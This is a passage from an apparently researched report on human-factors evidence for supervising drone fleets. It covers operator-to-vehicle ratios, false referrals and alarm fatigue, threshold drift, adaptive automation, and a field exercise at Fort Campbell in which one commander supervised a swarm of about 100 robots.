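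Differences in autonomy explain part of the range. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues divide the work into flying the vehicle, navigating, and managing the mission. Every experiment in their review automated the basic flying. Operators who also had some automated help with navigation, and a computer that proposed actions for approval, could typically handle four or five vehicles. The figures of 8 to 12 came from vehicles that navigated with little or no human help. The figure of 8 was for search munitions that were supposed to find targets and divide the work among themselves, which no munitions in service could yet do.

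The studies by Porat and colleagues show that the kind of task matters just as much. Noticing a red fault icon takes a moment, and one person can do it for more than a dozen drones. Finding the cause of the fault takes minutes, and watching a video feed for suspicious vehicles requires constant attention.

The rate of events can change how many vehicles one operator can supervise, even when the task and the vehicles stay the same. In the busier four-drone missions, a new planning problem came up about once every nine minutes per drone. That is close to the rate in the earlier invented example, in which one operator could serve 17 drones. But that operator only judges photographs, at 24 seconds each. Cummings and Mitchell's participants struggled with four drones while having to rearrange attacks, watch for threats and answer a commander.

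The number of drones one operator can supervise also depends on the standard of success. In most of the experiments that Cummings, Bruni and colleagues reviewed, an expert watched the operator and judged whether the performance was acceptable. They preferred to add up costs, including fuel, missed targets and delays. For one simulation of attack drones, this method produced two figures that a planner could quote. It predicted that performance would be best with two to four drones and would get significantly worse beyond about five.

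All these numbers are also for fleets of similar vehicles. In Nehme and Cummings's computer model of mixed fleets, the effect of mixing depended heavily on whether it made the operator more or less busy.

### Quick answers and right answers

Most of these experiments measured how quickly people responded or how much work they completed. Those measures are reasonable for a delivery fleet, but they leave out whether the operator decided doubtful cases correctly.

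In an experiment by Carretta and colleagues, participants hit the same share of targets with 16 munitions as with 4, but engaged them less efficiently as the number of munitions grew. Hit rate alone would miss this loss of efficiency, and it also doesn't show how often an operator attacks the wrong object.

In an experiment by Porat and colleagues, a single operator with three drones and the improved tools failed to report 3 percent of the vehicles that left the building, compared with 1 percent for a team of three operators. The single operator missed 0.5 percent of the suspicious vehicles, and the team missed none. These are good results for one person, but the vehicles had clear identifying features, and the difficulty was in seeing them at the right moment.

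The worrying results come from experiments that counted attacks on the wrong targets. Dunlap (2006), as described by Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, tested operators with four, six and eight armed drones that proposed their own plans for approval. The proposals were usually right, and operators got into the habit of accepting them. At higher levels of automation, operators destroyed more non-targets. The final design limited each operator to four drones.

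The 2006 simulation by Cummings and Mitchell, described earlier, showed the same problem when the automation was close to management by exception. Their 2008 analysis measured only waiting times, and on that measure management by exception performed best. An army that used those waiting times to set its operator-to-vehicle ratio would therefore choose the arrangement in which operators were most likely to let a mistaken attack go ahead.

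## Experiments and workplace studies on false referrals

A false referral is a case that needed no action, such as a fishing boat that the software flagged as possibly the target. People can learn to disregard a machine when most of its referrals are false, whereas Dunlap's operators learned to accept whatever the machine proposed.

False referrals are hard to avoid when real targets are rare. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* gives three or four cancers per 1,000 women screened for breast cancer in North America. If targets are about as rare among boats, 1,000 boats include about 4 targets. Software that refers all 4, along with 5 percent of the harmless boats, sends the operator about 54 cases. About 50 of those are false, even though the software sorted 95 percent of the boats correctly.

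### Acting on an alert and trusting silence

In 2001, Joachim Meyer distinguished two ways people respond to a warning system, compliance and reliance. Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, define compliance as the tendency to act when an alert comes and reliance as the tendency to hold back when none does. A drone operator complies by opening a referral promptly and taking it seriously, and relies on the software by leaving alone the drones that have referred nothing.

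In theory, false alarms give people less reason to comply with an alert but no less reason to rely on silence, and missed events do the opposite. If the software refers far too many boats but never misses a target, the operator should be sceptical of each referral and completely ignore any drone that hasn't referred anything.

The loss of compliance is often called the cry-wolf effect. The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied it by threatening people with a shock and giving them three successive warnings before it was due. Participants had three minutes to protect themselves, and most of those who did so acted at the first warning. He found that false alarms affected their fear and their protective behaviour. But these participants were protecting themselves, whereas a drone operator who ignores a referral usually puts somebody else at risk.

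Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, found that about 90 percent of people matched their response rate to the share of alarms they expected to be true. The other 10 percent or so responded to all or none. Matching is often a poor strategy. Suppose one referral in four is real and the operator can't tell which are real without opening them. An operator who opens a quarter of them at random finds only a quarter of the real targets. The operator should open every case if missing a target does much more harm than opening a false referral, and none otherwise.

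In *Human operators’ blind compliance, reliance, and dependence behaviors*, Schuler and Yang pooled 68 measurements from eight publications of how often people followed an aid without checking the raw information while also doing a second task. For every 10-point rise in the percentage of alerts that were true, people acted on alerts without checking about 8 points more often. When the aid was silent, they relied on it without checking about 9 points more often for every 10-point rise in the percentage of silences that were correct.

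*Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) reports a larger analysis in which people also checked more when the aid was worse. That is a healthy response, but it takes time, and an operator with 20 of the invented drones has less than six seconds per case. In Schuler's own experiments, participants accepted some loss of accuracy to give more attention to a tracking task, which suggests that people sometimes neglect alerts deliberately in favor of other work.

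### False alarms against misses

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, compared the effects of false alarms and missed failures. Thirty-two students used a joystick to hold a drifting ball in place while watching a gauge made deliberately hard to read. The gauge failed, meaning it left its safe range, in 40 of the 80 trials, and the students had to press a key when it did. One group had no help, and another had a voice alert that was always right. A third group's alert caught all 40 failures but also sounded in 32 of the 40 normal trials. The fourth group's alert never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The third and fourth groups' alerts were each right in 60 percent of trials, and the students knew which kind of error to expect.

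| Aid | Average response time, all failures | Average response time after a true alert | Detection score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 seconds | – | 3.03 |
| Always right | 0.42 seconds | 0.41 seconds | 3.20 |
| False alarms | 1.91 seconds | 1.69 seconds | 2.04 |
| Misses | 0.88 seconds | 0.37 seconds | 2.61 |

Students with the aid that missed failures responded to its alerts as quickly as those with the perfect aid, so misses did not reduce compliance. Students with the false-alarm aid took about four times as long to respond to a true alert. They eventually agreed with 93 percent of the true alerts and 35 percent of the false ones, so they were mostly double-checking the gauge rather than ignoring the spoken alerts.

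False alarms also damaged reliance, which the theory doesn't predict. This aid never missed a failure, so the students could have ignored the gauge until the voice spoke. They kept watching it anyway, and their tracking suffered. Their average tracking error was 243, compared with 182 for the group whose aid missed failures and about 100 to 130 for the other two groups. The difference between 243 and 182 was not statistically significant. *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, by Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, describes an earlier, similar test that tracked pilots' eyes. According to Dixon and colleagues, frequent false alarms in that test drew attention to the raw data and away from other tasks.

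The false-alarm group heard 72 alerts and the other group heard 8, so some of the harm may have come from the number of interruptions rather than from their being false. This weakness in the comparison matters less for drone operators, because software that sends more false referrals usually sends more referrals overall.

Results from other settings are less consistent. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites simulator studies in which drivers complied with warnings about equally often at different false-alarm rates. In one study, false alarms even helped, because drivers who ignored the system were less affected when it missed a hazard.

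### The 70 percent estimate

Wickens and Dixon compared experiments in which people worked with and without an imperfect aid. They estimated in 2007 that an aid that is right less than about 70 percent of the time is worse than no aid. This figure is unrelated to the 70 percent limit on an operator's utilisation.

Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, repeated the analysis more rigorously for the US Federal Aviation Administration. Using 12 studies, they put the crossover between harm and help at 65 percent reliability. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 39 to 72 percent, so an aid that is right half the time could help or do harm.

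A bigger problem is deciding what counts as "right." Rein and colleagues tested whether software that predicts conflicts between aircraft was accurate enough to put on controllers' radar screens. It passed when they counted all the pairs of aircraft it correctly left unflagged, and failed when they counted none. Counting correct non-referrals has a similar effect with the boats, where software that never refers anything is useless but still right about 99.6 percent of them.

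To decide how many false referrals are too many, a designer needs a limit on the share of alerts that are false, but Rein and colleagues could not find one in the literature. The experiment by Dixon and colleagues shows why overall accuracy is not a substitute. It tested two aids that were both 60 percent reliable. Students watched the gauge about as well with the aid that missed failures as they did without help, but clearly worse with the aid that raised false alarms.

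People sometimes keep using an aid that harms their performance. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* notes that people often rely on flawed automation to save effort for other tasks. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* reports that most studies find the opposite mistake, in which people overrule an alarm system so often that they and the system together do worse than the system alone.

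### Missing the target when it finally comes

An operator who opens every referral can still miss a real target after a long run of false ones. The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search images for targets and varied how many of the images contained one. People missed 7 percent of targets when 50 percent of images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

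Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons of rare and more common targets from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more inclined to answer that nothing was there, but they were no worse at telling targets from clutter. Professionals showed no reliable advantage over novices. The smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so the average may be too high, but the direction of the shift is among the best-established findings in this field.

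Referral software should reduce the problem, because it removes most of the empty images. In the boat example, real targets make up 0.4 percent of all boats but about 7 percent of the cases the operator sees. Seven percent is still well within the range that Caruso and colleagues count as rare.

The shift towards answering "nothing there" was larger when people learned after each answer whether they had been right, probably because the feedback kept confirming that targets were rare. In some experiments without feedback, people who sorted items one at a time did the reverse and widened a category as its members became scarcer. A drone operator who judges one boat after another, and seldom learns what the boats were, may be closer to that situation. After a hundred fishing boats, the operator might become too ready to call the next one a target. In more realistic tasks, such as spotting road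 hazards or abnormal blood cells, withholding feedback removed the bias towards "nothing there" without producing an opposite one.

### Hospitals and security centres

People become less responsive to alarms after hearing too many that don't matter. This is called alarm fatigue, and its best-known workplace record comes from hospitals. Drew and colleagues (2014) recorded alarms from five intensive care units in San Francisco for 31 days. The monitors produced more than 2.5 million alarms, of which 381,560 made a sound, or 187 per bed per day. The researchers examined 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms and judged 89 percent false. Even a true alarm may need no response. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, estimated in 2013 that 85 to 99 percent of alarms required no clinical action. It had also received reports of 80 alarm-related deaths over three and a half years.

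Much of this noise comes from default limits that don't suit the patients. Whalen and colleagues (2014) describe a cardiac unit at Boston Medical Center that changed its limits for heart rate and silenced some lower-level warnings. Audible alarms fell by 89 percent, from 87,823 a week to 9,967, and the hospital reported no resulting harm to patients. This is good evidence that the original limits were poor, but weaker evidence that the new ones are safe, because one unit sees few of the emergencies that a silenced alarm might have caught.

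In security operations centres, analysts review software alerts about possible attacks on computer networks. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed and interviewed analysts for *99% False Positives*, whose title comes from one analyst's estimate. They found that many of the unwanted alerts correctly identified unusual activity, but the activity had a legitimate explanation that was not available to the software.

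The same could easily happen at sea. A drone might correctly report a fast grey boat with no transponder, which the operator knows is the coastguard on exercise. A better image classifier would refer that boat just as often. Giving the software the coastguard's schedule would remove the referral without changing the threshold, so it wouldn't hide any other boat from the operator.

### Haste, inattention and looser thresholds

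When false referrals pile up, review can get worse in three ways that leave different traces.

The operator may answer faster and less carefully. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes experiments in which people searching for rare threats looked at fewer objects in each image and were quicker to answer that no threat was there. In a drone operator's log, handling times would get shorter, though every case would still have an answer.

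The operator may instead stop paying attention to the image on the screen. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls. After a quarter of the searches, they asked participants whether they had been thinking about something else. People whose minds had wandered were less accurate and took longer to report that there was no T. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the effect of the T being rare. The participants were online volunteers who did 1,420 searches for £12, so boredom may have played a larger part than it would in a command post.

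Haste shortens handling times and inattention lengthens them, so an operator who is prone to both could have a normal average. A useful log therefore has to show the spread of times and the cases that got no answer. *The WACDT, a modern vigilance task for network defense* simulates an analyst's work and similarly counts wrong answers separately from missing ones, minute by minute.

Finally, the organisation may loosen the referral threshold so that the machine decides more cases. It can do this deliberately, using the formulas described earlier with a stated penalty for errors. Threshold drift happens when managers loosen the threshold step by step because the queue is too long or the operators complain, and nobody measures the machine's resulting errors. Those errors don't appear in the operator's own record, which may well improve because the operator has fewer cases and more time for each.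 Organisations can also refer more cases to operators, as North American air defenders did by changing their radar filters in 2023.

### What a looser threshold costs

The 20 invented drones refer 120 cases an hour to an operator who needs 24 seconds for each. In this example, the machine's preferred answer is right for 95 percent of the 40 cases where its confidence is highest, 85 percent of the next 40 and 70 percent of the last 40. If it decided every case alone, it would make 2, 6 and 12 errors in the three groups. The table shows what happens as the machine refers fewer cases. The last column assumes a one-minute deadline, after which the system removes the case from the operator's queue and uses the machine's preferred answer.

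| Cases referred | Referrals an hour | Average time to an answer, no deadline | Unreviewed errors an hour, no deadline | Unreviewed errors an hour, one-minute deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three groups | 120 | 2 minutes | 0 | 3.2 |
| The two less certain groups | 80 | 51 seconds | 2 | 3.5 |
| Only the least certain group | 40 | 33 seconds | 8 | 8.4 |

The first step cuts the average answer time by 69 seconds and lets 2 errors an hour through. The second step removes the same number of referrals, but it saves only 18 seconds and lets through 6 more errors. A manager who watched only the queue would see both steps as improvements, because the queue doesn't show the errors.

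Because referrals expire at a deadline, there is a good case for the first step, which is to stop referring the 40 cases the machine is surest about. With all 120 referrals, 19 cases expire each hour, and the machine decides about 3 of them wrongly. Dropping the 40 surest cases leaves the total number of mistakes almost unchanged. If the lighter load also helped the operator catch 3 percent more of the machine's errors, which is plausible given how people respond to false alarms, the looser threshold would produce fewer mistakes overall.

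Loosening the threshold sometimes corrects a poor initial setting. According to *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality* (Ugarov et al., 2026), the best setting depends on how much a missed danger and a false warning would each harm the user. The original threshold was a guess about those harms, often made before anyone had run the system for a week, so it shouldn't be kept just because it came first.

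### Telling a correction from drift

Most of the evidence that would settle the matter is in the cases the machine no longer refers. The system can send the operator a random sample of them, unmarked and mixed in with the ordinary referrals. After the first step in the example, sampling one in ten would add 4 cases an hour, or 96 seconds of work. At the expected error rate of 5 percent, 400 sampled cases should contain about 20 errors. If the operator found 60, either the threshold would be too loose or the software would have got worse since someone set the threshold.

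Sampling is less reassuring when errors are rare but terrible. If 300 sampled cases contain no mistaken attack, the true rate could still be as high as 1 percent.

Test cases with known answers can show whether the operator is still looking. Airport X-ray machines in many countries insert fake weapons into images of real bags and tell screeners when they have found one. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested a similar idea on 102 students. The researchers added 50 searches with feedback to a run of 250 in which only a tenth had a target. The students then found more of the real targets, and false alarms stayed rare. They took an average of 2.99 seconds to decide that nothing was there, up from 2.76.

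The benefit depended on how closely the test targets resembled the real ones, so pictures of last year's boats may not help operators much in spotting this year's. The results also vary between tasks. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserted test cases did no better than having two people read each scan. Test cases also make targets seem more common, which changes the behaviour they are supposed to measure, so an operator who does well with them may do worse once they are removed.

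The organisation also needs a dated log of every change to the threshold, with the reason, the name of the person who approved it and the error rate that person expected. If the error rate in the sampled cases later matches the expected rate, the change was a correction. If the log gives only queue length as the reason, nobody can tell whether it was. The organisation should compare each new setting with the original as well as the previous one, because a series of small changes can take most doubtful cases away from the operator without anyone having decided to do so.

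## Experiments with automation that takes over when the operator is overloaded

Adaptive automation takes over tasks when an individual operator's measured or estimated load gets too high, and hands them back when the load falls. By contrast, a manager who loosens a referral threshold changes it for every operator, busy or not.

*Enhancing the effectiveness of human robot teaming with a closed loop system* (2019) compares this kind of control to a thermostat. An adaptive system measures the operator's workload, compares it with a target level and turns automation on or off. The target is a moderate workload, because an operator with too little to do can lose track of the drones.

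Researchers often justify a change in automation by saying that the operator's workload is too high or too low, but *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* acknowledges that this idea is hard to make concrete. Parasuraman, Cosenzo and de Visser (2009), in *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, list four basic triggers: events, performance, bodily signals and models of the operator. For referrals, the length of the queue is another obvious trigger.

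| Trigger | Example for a drone operator | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Several drones enter smoke | Designers have to foresee the event |
| Task performance | The operator misses two alerts | Help comes after performance has dropped |
| Queue length | Four cases are waiting | Leaves out the operator's other work |
| Model of the operator | Software adds up the demands of current tasks | Treats all operators as alike |
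| Bodily signals | Heart rate, gaze or brain activity changes | One signal can have several causes |

### Adaptive help that was almost always on

The experiment described earlier, in which people missed most of the icons that jumped on a map, laid the groundwork for the main test of adaptive help by Parasuraman and colleagues. In the main test, 16 people each ran twelve five-minute missions. They identified targets spotted by a drone, gave orders to a ground robot whenever it stopped, answered radio calls and reported jumping icons.

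In some missions, operators had no help. In others, target-recognition software took over identifying targets halfway through. In the adaptive missions, the software took over at that point only if the operator had noticed fewer than half of the first four jumps.

In the second half of the missions, people noticed 22.6 percent of jumps when they had no help, 42.9 percent when the software always came on, and 57.8 percent in the adaptive missions. They rated their workload at 42.5, 32.5 and 23.8 out of 100, respectively.

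These results are poor evidence that the software needs to be adaptive, because the adaptive missions provided almost exactly the same help as the fixed ones. Nearly everyone missed enough jumps to trigger the software, so it stayed off in only 4 of the 64 adaptive missions. When the radio work was harder, it came on every time, at the same moment as in the fixed missions, and stayed on until the end. Better timing can't explain an advantage in those missions, and the effect of the help did not differ significantly between easy and hard radio work. The experiment is still good evidence that target-recognition software frees attention for the map.

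De Visser and Parasuraman's 2011 experiments, reviewed in Johnson's *Teaming With Technology* (2025), compared adaptive target recognition, which came on only when the task was demanding, with a fixed version and with no help. Participants reported lower workload with the adaptive version than in either other condition, and more trust in the robots than with the fixed version. But the adaptive and fixed versions differed in both the amount of help and its timing, so the comparison can't show which of the two mattered.

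Johnson pooled 35 studies and found that adaptive automation improved performance by about 0.35 standard deviations and reduced workload by about 0.5. The comparison groups had fixed automation or none, and Johnson also classed user-activated systems as adaptive. These averages therefore can't show that automatic triggers activate the automation at good moments.

### Testing the timing

A fair test gives the comparison group the same amount of help at moments unrelated to their workload. *Adaptive Automation for Multiple Aerial Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Ruff, Calhoun and colleagues, 2013) came close to this with two groups supervising several simulated drones. The level of automation changed with the operator's performance in one group and on a timetable in the other. The groups did not differ significantly in performance, so the benefit seen in earlier experiments may have come from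 any change in the level of automation, which could have made people pay attention.

However, the performance-triggered group had significantly more switches, so the two groups didn't get the same treatment. Ruff and colleagues recommended a follow-up with yoked participants, in which each person in the comparison group gets exactly the switches that a partner triggered.

Such a test already existed for a simpler task. For some participants, software switched a tracking task between manual and automatic according to their own brain activity. The others were yoked, meaning each got a partner's sequence of switches. Among the 36 participants, those whose own brain activity controlled the switching performed better and had a lower workload.

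The best evidence from a drone task is *Performance Enhancement in a UAV Task Using Psychophysiologically Determined Adaptive Aiding* (Wilson and Russell, 2007). A neural network estimated operators' workload from bodily signals in real time, and the system provided help when workload was high. Operators did better with this help than with none, and significantly better than when help came at random. The gain was larger when the workload limit that triggered help was set for each operator instead of from a group average.

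### How far bodily signals can be trusted

That success may not carry over easily to a cockpit or command post. *Human limits in next-generation fighter aviation* describes a simulator mission flown by 14 experienced F-16 pilots. Measures of brain activity, heart rate and skin conductance together explained only 2.2 percent of the variation in the workload the pilots reported. The result may be poor partly because the easier and harder parts of the mission differed only modestly, but differences of that size are probably common in real work.

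The speed of estimating workload is less of an obstacle. *One size does not fit all* estimated workload from as little as 12 seconds of data, though it describes using such estimates to turn on automation only as theoretically possible.

Even an accurate estimate of the operator's state doesn't settle what the machine should do. In *Operator state monitoring and the next generation of adaptive automation*, Vogl (2026) notes that the same bodily change may reflect workload, stress, fatigue, surprise or a faulty sensor, and that detecting a change doesn't show that help from the machine will be useful. In one experiment that Vogl reviews, tasks moved between person and machine more often when the trigger was heart rate than when it was performance, and the benefits varied from task to task. When the machine helps, it also changes the signals that the system will use for its next decision.

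Johnson found the largest gains with triggers based on the operator's state, and the smallest and least consistent gains with triggers based on performance. Some operators worried that the machine would take over as soon as they faltered. Johnson's ranking draws on different studies with different tasks, so it is weaker evidence than Wilson and Russell's direct comparison with help given at random.

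### Should the machine or the operator decide?

In adaptable automation, the operator decides when to hand over a task. *What to Automate* (2013) gives the example of an aircraft autopilot, whose level of automation the pilot can adjust at any time.

In *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation*, Miller and Parasuraman argue that operators should be able to delegate to machines much as they would to people. Their system, Playbook, which they prototyped for planning drone missions, borrows the idea of a "play" from team sports. The operator and the machine work from the same breakdown of each job into smaller tasks, so the operator can call a whole play, such as searching a harbour, or give instructions for one part of it.

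Operators who delegate know what they have handed over, and the machine doesn't surprise them. But delegating takes attention, and a busy operator has little to spare. Operators may also fail to see that they need help, as often happened in the four-drone experiment.

In *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues found that workload was lower when brain signals switched a tracking task between manual and automatic than when people switched it themselves. They tested the two systems in separate experiments, so differences between the participants may have contributed.

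More recent evidence favours leaving the final decision to the operator. *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 US Army aviators on four simultaneous tasks: tracking a target, watching warning lights, managing fuel and answering radio calls. A model assigned a workload score to each of 192 combinations of task demands. When the score passed a limit, the system either took over a task or suggested that the aviator hand it over.

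Aviators averaged 0.84 out of 1 on questions about their understanding of the situation when they decided to hand tasks to the machine, and 0.64 when the system decided. Their radio scores averaged 69 when they decided and 44 when the system did, but their workload ratings hardly differed. The gap in understanding may be partly due to a question about which tasks the machine had recently taken over, which is easier to remember for someone who made the switch. On questions about what was on the screen at that moment, aviators did slightly better when the system decided.

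Vogl and colleagues also conclude that a panel explaining the system's reasons did harm. This is hard to accept, because aviators averaged about 0.6 with the panel and 0.3 without it on questions about what would happen next. The experiment also can't show that the workload model's timing was good, because every version used the same model and none was compared with unaided work or randomly timed automation.

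A suggestion also doesn't help an operator who is too overloaded to notice it. One compromise is to let the operator set the rules before the shift gets busy, for example by telling the software to take over route planning whenever four cases are waiting. The software could then act at once, and the operator would know what to expect.

### Late help, repeated switching and handback

The performance trigger in the 2009 experiment needed two and a half minutes of evidence before it could act. If referrals had a one-minute deadline, many would have expired by then.

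A queue trigger can act sooner, but then it may act too often. In the invented example, a new case with three ahead of it would wait 72 seconds on average, so to protect a one-minute deadline, the system has to step in when the operator has three cases. Without help, the operator would have at least three cases 6 percent of the time with 10 drones and 51 percent of the time with 20, so with 20 drones the help would be needed for about half the shift. Such a trigger suits occasional rushes but can't make up for a fleet that is too large.

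With any trigger, a task can switch back and forth between the operator and the automation. When the automation takes over, the operator's load falls, so the task goes back to the operator and the load rises again. Setting separate limits for taking over and handing back reduces this switching. For example, a system might take over a task at eight cases and return it at two. But a wider gap between the limits also leaves the task with the automation for longer.

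Operators face a handback problem when they have to resume a task they didn't follow while it was automated. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, tested how well 204 students stepped in when software failed in a simulation of air traffic control. The software correctly handled 24 of 30 pairs of aircraft on course to pass too close to each other, and missed the other six. It changed an aircraft's altitude by itself for half the students, and only highlighted pairs that might be in danger for the rest. The students who were given only highlighting resolved the missed conflicts faster.

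Students also resolved fewer of the missed conflicts after reporting a higher workload or more fatigue than they usually did. These failures were unannounced, which probably made them harder to handle than a planned handback. Still, a system that returns a task as soon as the queue clears may return it to an operator who is still tired from the busy period. The 2009 experiment couldn't test this because its software stayed on until each mission ended.

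### Which task to hand over

In the experiments by Parasuraman, de Visser and their colleagues, the machine took over the identification of targets, which is the decision that referrals are supposed to leave to a person. If a drone fleet worked the same way, smoke or an unfamiliar decoy would fill the operator's queue, the overload would trigger the software, and human review would stop just when there were the most doubtful cases. A threshold that loosens as the backlog grows has the same effect, but unlike a trigger based on heart rate, it at least depends on how sure the machine is about each case.

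The 2009 experiment can't show how much harm this would do, because Parasuraman and colleagues analysed target identification only for the part of each mission before the software took over. The improvements they report are in noticing changes on the map, answering questions and handling radio calls.

Harder radio work reduced the share of icon jumps that people noticed from 36 to 27 percent, so automated help with the radio might also have freed some attention, but the experiment didn't test this.

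Suppose an operator with 15 of the invented drones spends 60 percent of the time judging cases and 20 percent changing the drones' routes. Smoke then raises the number of referrals from 1.5 to 2 a minute. Judging them all would take 80 percent of the operator's time, and with the route changes there would be none to spare. The machine can bring the load back to 80 percent in two ways:

- It can decide a quarter of the cases itself, or 30 an hour. If it is right about 80 percent of them, it makes 6 errors an hour that nobody reviews.
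- It can take over the route changes. Some routes may be worse, but a person still judges every case.

The best task to automate depends on what kind of attention the operator is short of. *An adaptive supervisory-based human-robot teaming architecture* therefore estimates visual, auditory, speech, physical and cognitive workload separately. Researchers later took this approach to a field exercise with a swarm. An operator judging photographs would probably gain more from help with steering cameras than with the radio, because steering cameras also requires looking at a screen.

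Software can also help the operator with the case itself without deciding it. If it gathered the drone's recent history and the pictures of nearby boats, and this cut the average handling time from 24 seconds to 20, the average time to an answer with 20 drones would fall from 2 minutes to 1. The operator has to save this time on looking things up, not on examining the boat.

Automating the operator's other tasks frees only the time those tasks were taking. If the smoke raised referrals to 3 a minute, each minute would bring 72 seconds of judging, too much even for an operator with no other duties. The fleet would then need a second operator, or a default action that does no harm while cases wait.

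## A field exercise with one commander and a swarm of 100 robots

In November 2021, a commander wearing a virtual-reality headset sent dozens of drones and ground robots at a time through a mock town at Fort Campbell, a US Army base. The exercise was the last of six in OFFSET, a programme on urban swarm tactics run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Adams, Hamell and Walker, who belonged to the team that had built the swarm, measured the workload of the two people who took turns as commander. Their 2023 paper, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, concludes that one person can.

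The robots were small and cost roughly $750 to $3,900 each. Rovers drove through the streets and into buildings, while drones inspected walls and roofs. Up to 44 rovers and 139 drones took part, along with up to 100 simulated vehicles that the commander handled in the same way.

The figure of 100 depends on counting the simulated vehicles. On 16 November, one commander had 91 physical robots and sent out 74 of them in the first 35 minutes, many of them more than once. The count reached 103 only after the team added 30 simulated vehicles. In the shifts with workload measurements, no commander working alone sent out 100 physical robots.

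### Choosing a tactic for a group

The headset displayed a three-dimensional model of the town, similar to a sand table, which the commander could turn, enlarge and move. Icons showed each robot's battery level, radio contact and current task. Rings around known threats marked how close a robot could get before the threat could disable it.

Before each shift, the team wrote a mission plan in phases, and the commander started each phase with a virtual button. The commander could also point to a building and order a search of its exterior. Software called the dispatcher then picked nearby robots with suitable cameras, and the robots planned their own routes. When a drone's battery ran low, another could replace it automatically. In Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds*, Adams compares the commander to a quarterback who selects a play and makes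 minor adjustments. Operators who use Miller and Parasuraman's Playbook work in much the same way.

A ratio of 1 to 100 does not count the people who kept the swarm running. Team members changed drone batteries, which lasted 10 to 20 minutes, and acted as safety spotters. Others looked after the dispatcher and the radio network. One told the commander which plans and tactics to issue. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), by another OFFSET team, lists five human roles: a commander who kept an overview, an operator who gave the swarm its orders, a "health engineer" who watched the network and individual robots, a field operations officer and support staff.

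### How the researchers estimated workload

The exercise was a first outdoor trial of the method, mentioned earlier, that estimates different kinds of workload separately. A chest strap recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing and posture, a microphone recorded speech, and a meter recorded noise. Separate neural networks used these signals to estimate cognitive, physical, auditory and speech workload. The software added a figure for visual workload and weighted the five components equally to produce a score from 0 to 100 every five seconds. A score of 60 or more counted as overload.

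Of 12,181 usable scores, 377 counted as overload, or about half an hour in 17 hours. Adams and colleagues give this share as 3.2 percent, but it works out to 3.1 percent. No score was low enough to count as underload.

The percentage is less precise than it looks. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers filled in visual workload with an average from a model of a laboratory task in which one person supervised a single simulated aircraft. The score therefore couldn't rise when the commander had more to look at, although one of the two commanders said visual demands contributed most to workload. The noise meter kept failing, so the researchers replaced its bad readings with random values based on the good ones. For some shifts, they also used the model to fill in speech workload.

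Other errors pushed the score up. Stress raises the heart rate, and the software seems to have wrongly counted this as physical effort. The commanders also rated their own workload every ten minutes or so. Their ratings averaged 33 out of 100, while the software's estimates averaged 47. Changes in the score within a shift are better evidence than the total time above 60, because the filled-in visual figure stayed the same throughout and so could not have caused them.

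### Trouble with individual robots

The most overload scores came on 16 November, when visitors watched and the team tried to keep as many robots moving as possible. That shift had 127 overload scores, 70 of them in the first 35 minutes. The highest, 70.2, came seven minutes after the start, while the commander was trying to work out which drones were still stuck above the launch area and whether those coming back had finished their tasks or been disabled by mock enemies. Later, the score stayed above 60 for more than three and a half minutes while the commander tried to find out how many robots were still active and how many needed new batteries.

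The longest overload happened on 17 November, a windy day when the radio network kept failing, and lasted four minutes and 15 seconds. The team was restarting the system with only 30 simulated vehicles, and the commander was trying to issue orders that didn't go through.

One commander reported feeling "red lined" when having to select robots one by one. The dispatcher assigned physical and simulated drones to the same tasks, so the commander sometimes had to pick out the simulated ones by hand, knowing that launching a real drone by mistake could endanger the safety crew.

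The scores don't show a consistent link between overload and the size of the swarm. One commander was overloaded 9.5 percent of the time with 26 simulated vehicles, but only 0.5 percent of the time in a shift with about 90 physical robots. The other was overloaded 2.3 percent of the time with 27 physical robots and 7.7 percent with 91. The missions, faults and working sensors differed between shifts, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of size. But they fit the commanders' view that the hard part was dealing with individual robots.

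### Targets that carried labels

The commanders had very few doubtful cases to judge because DARPA had marked everything of interest in the town with printed square tags, similar to barcodes. A robot's camera read the number on a tag, and a lookup table gave its meaning, such as a civilian, an enemy, a bomb or the target of the mission. Once a robot had read a tag correctly, nobody needed to work out what a blurred picture showed.

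Adams and colleagues acknowledge that real image recognition could produce false identifications or require the display to show the software's confidence. Either could increase the commander's workload, though they say they can only guess by how much. Live video might help the commander check a find, but the team had found it of little use outdoors in earlier exercises because the pictures were poor, the network couldn't carry many of them, and robots often lost contact. Robots inside buildings had no contact at all, so one with a doubtful case would have had to come out before it could refer the case to the commander.

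Even outdoors, robots needed a clear line of sight to the base station. At one point, the positions on the commander's display were at least half a minute out of date. "We were flying blind," the commander said. If an operator had one minute to answer a referred case, a 30-second delay would use up half that time before the operator saw it.

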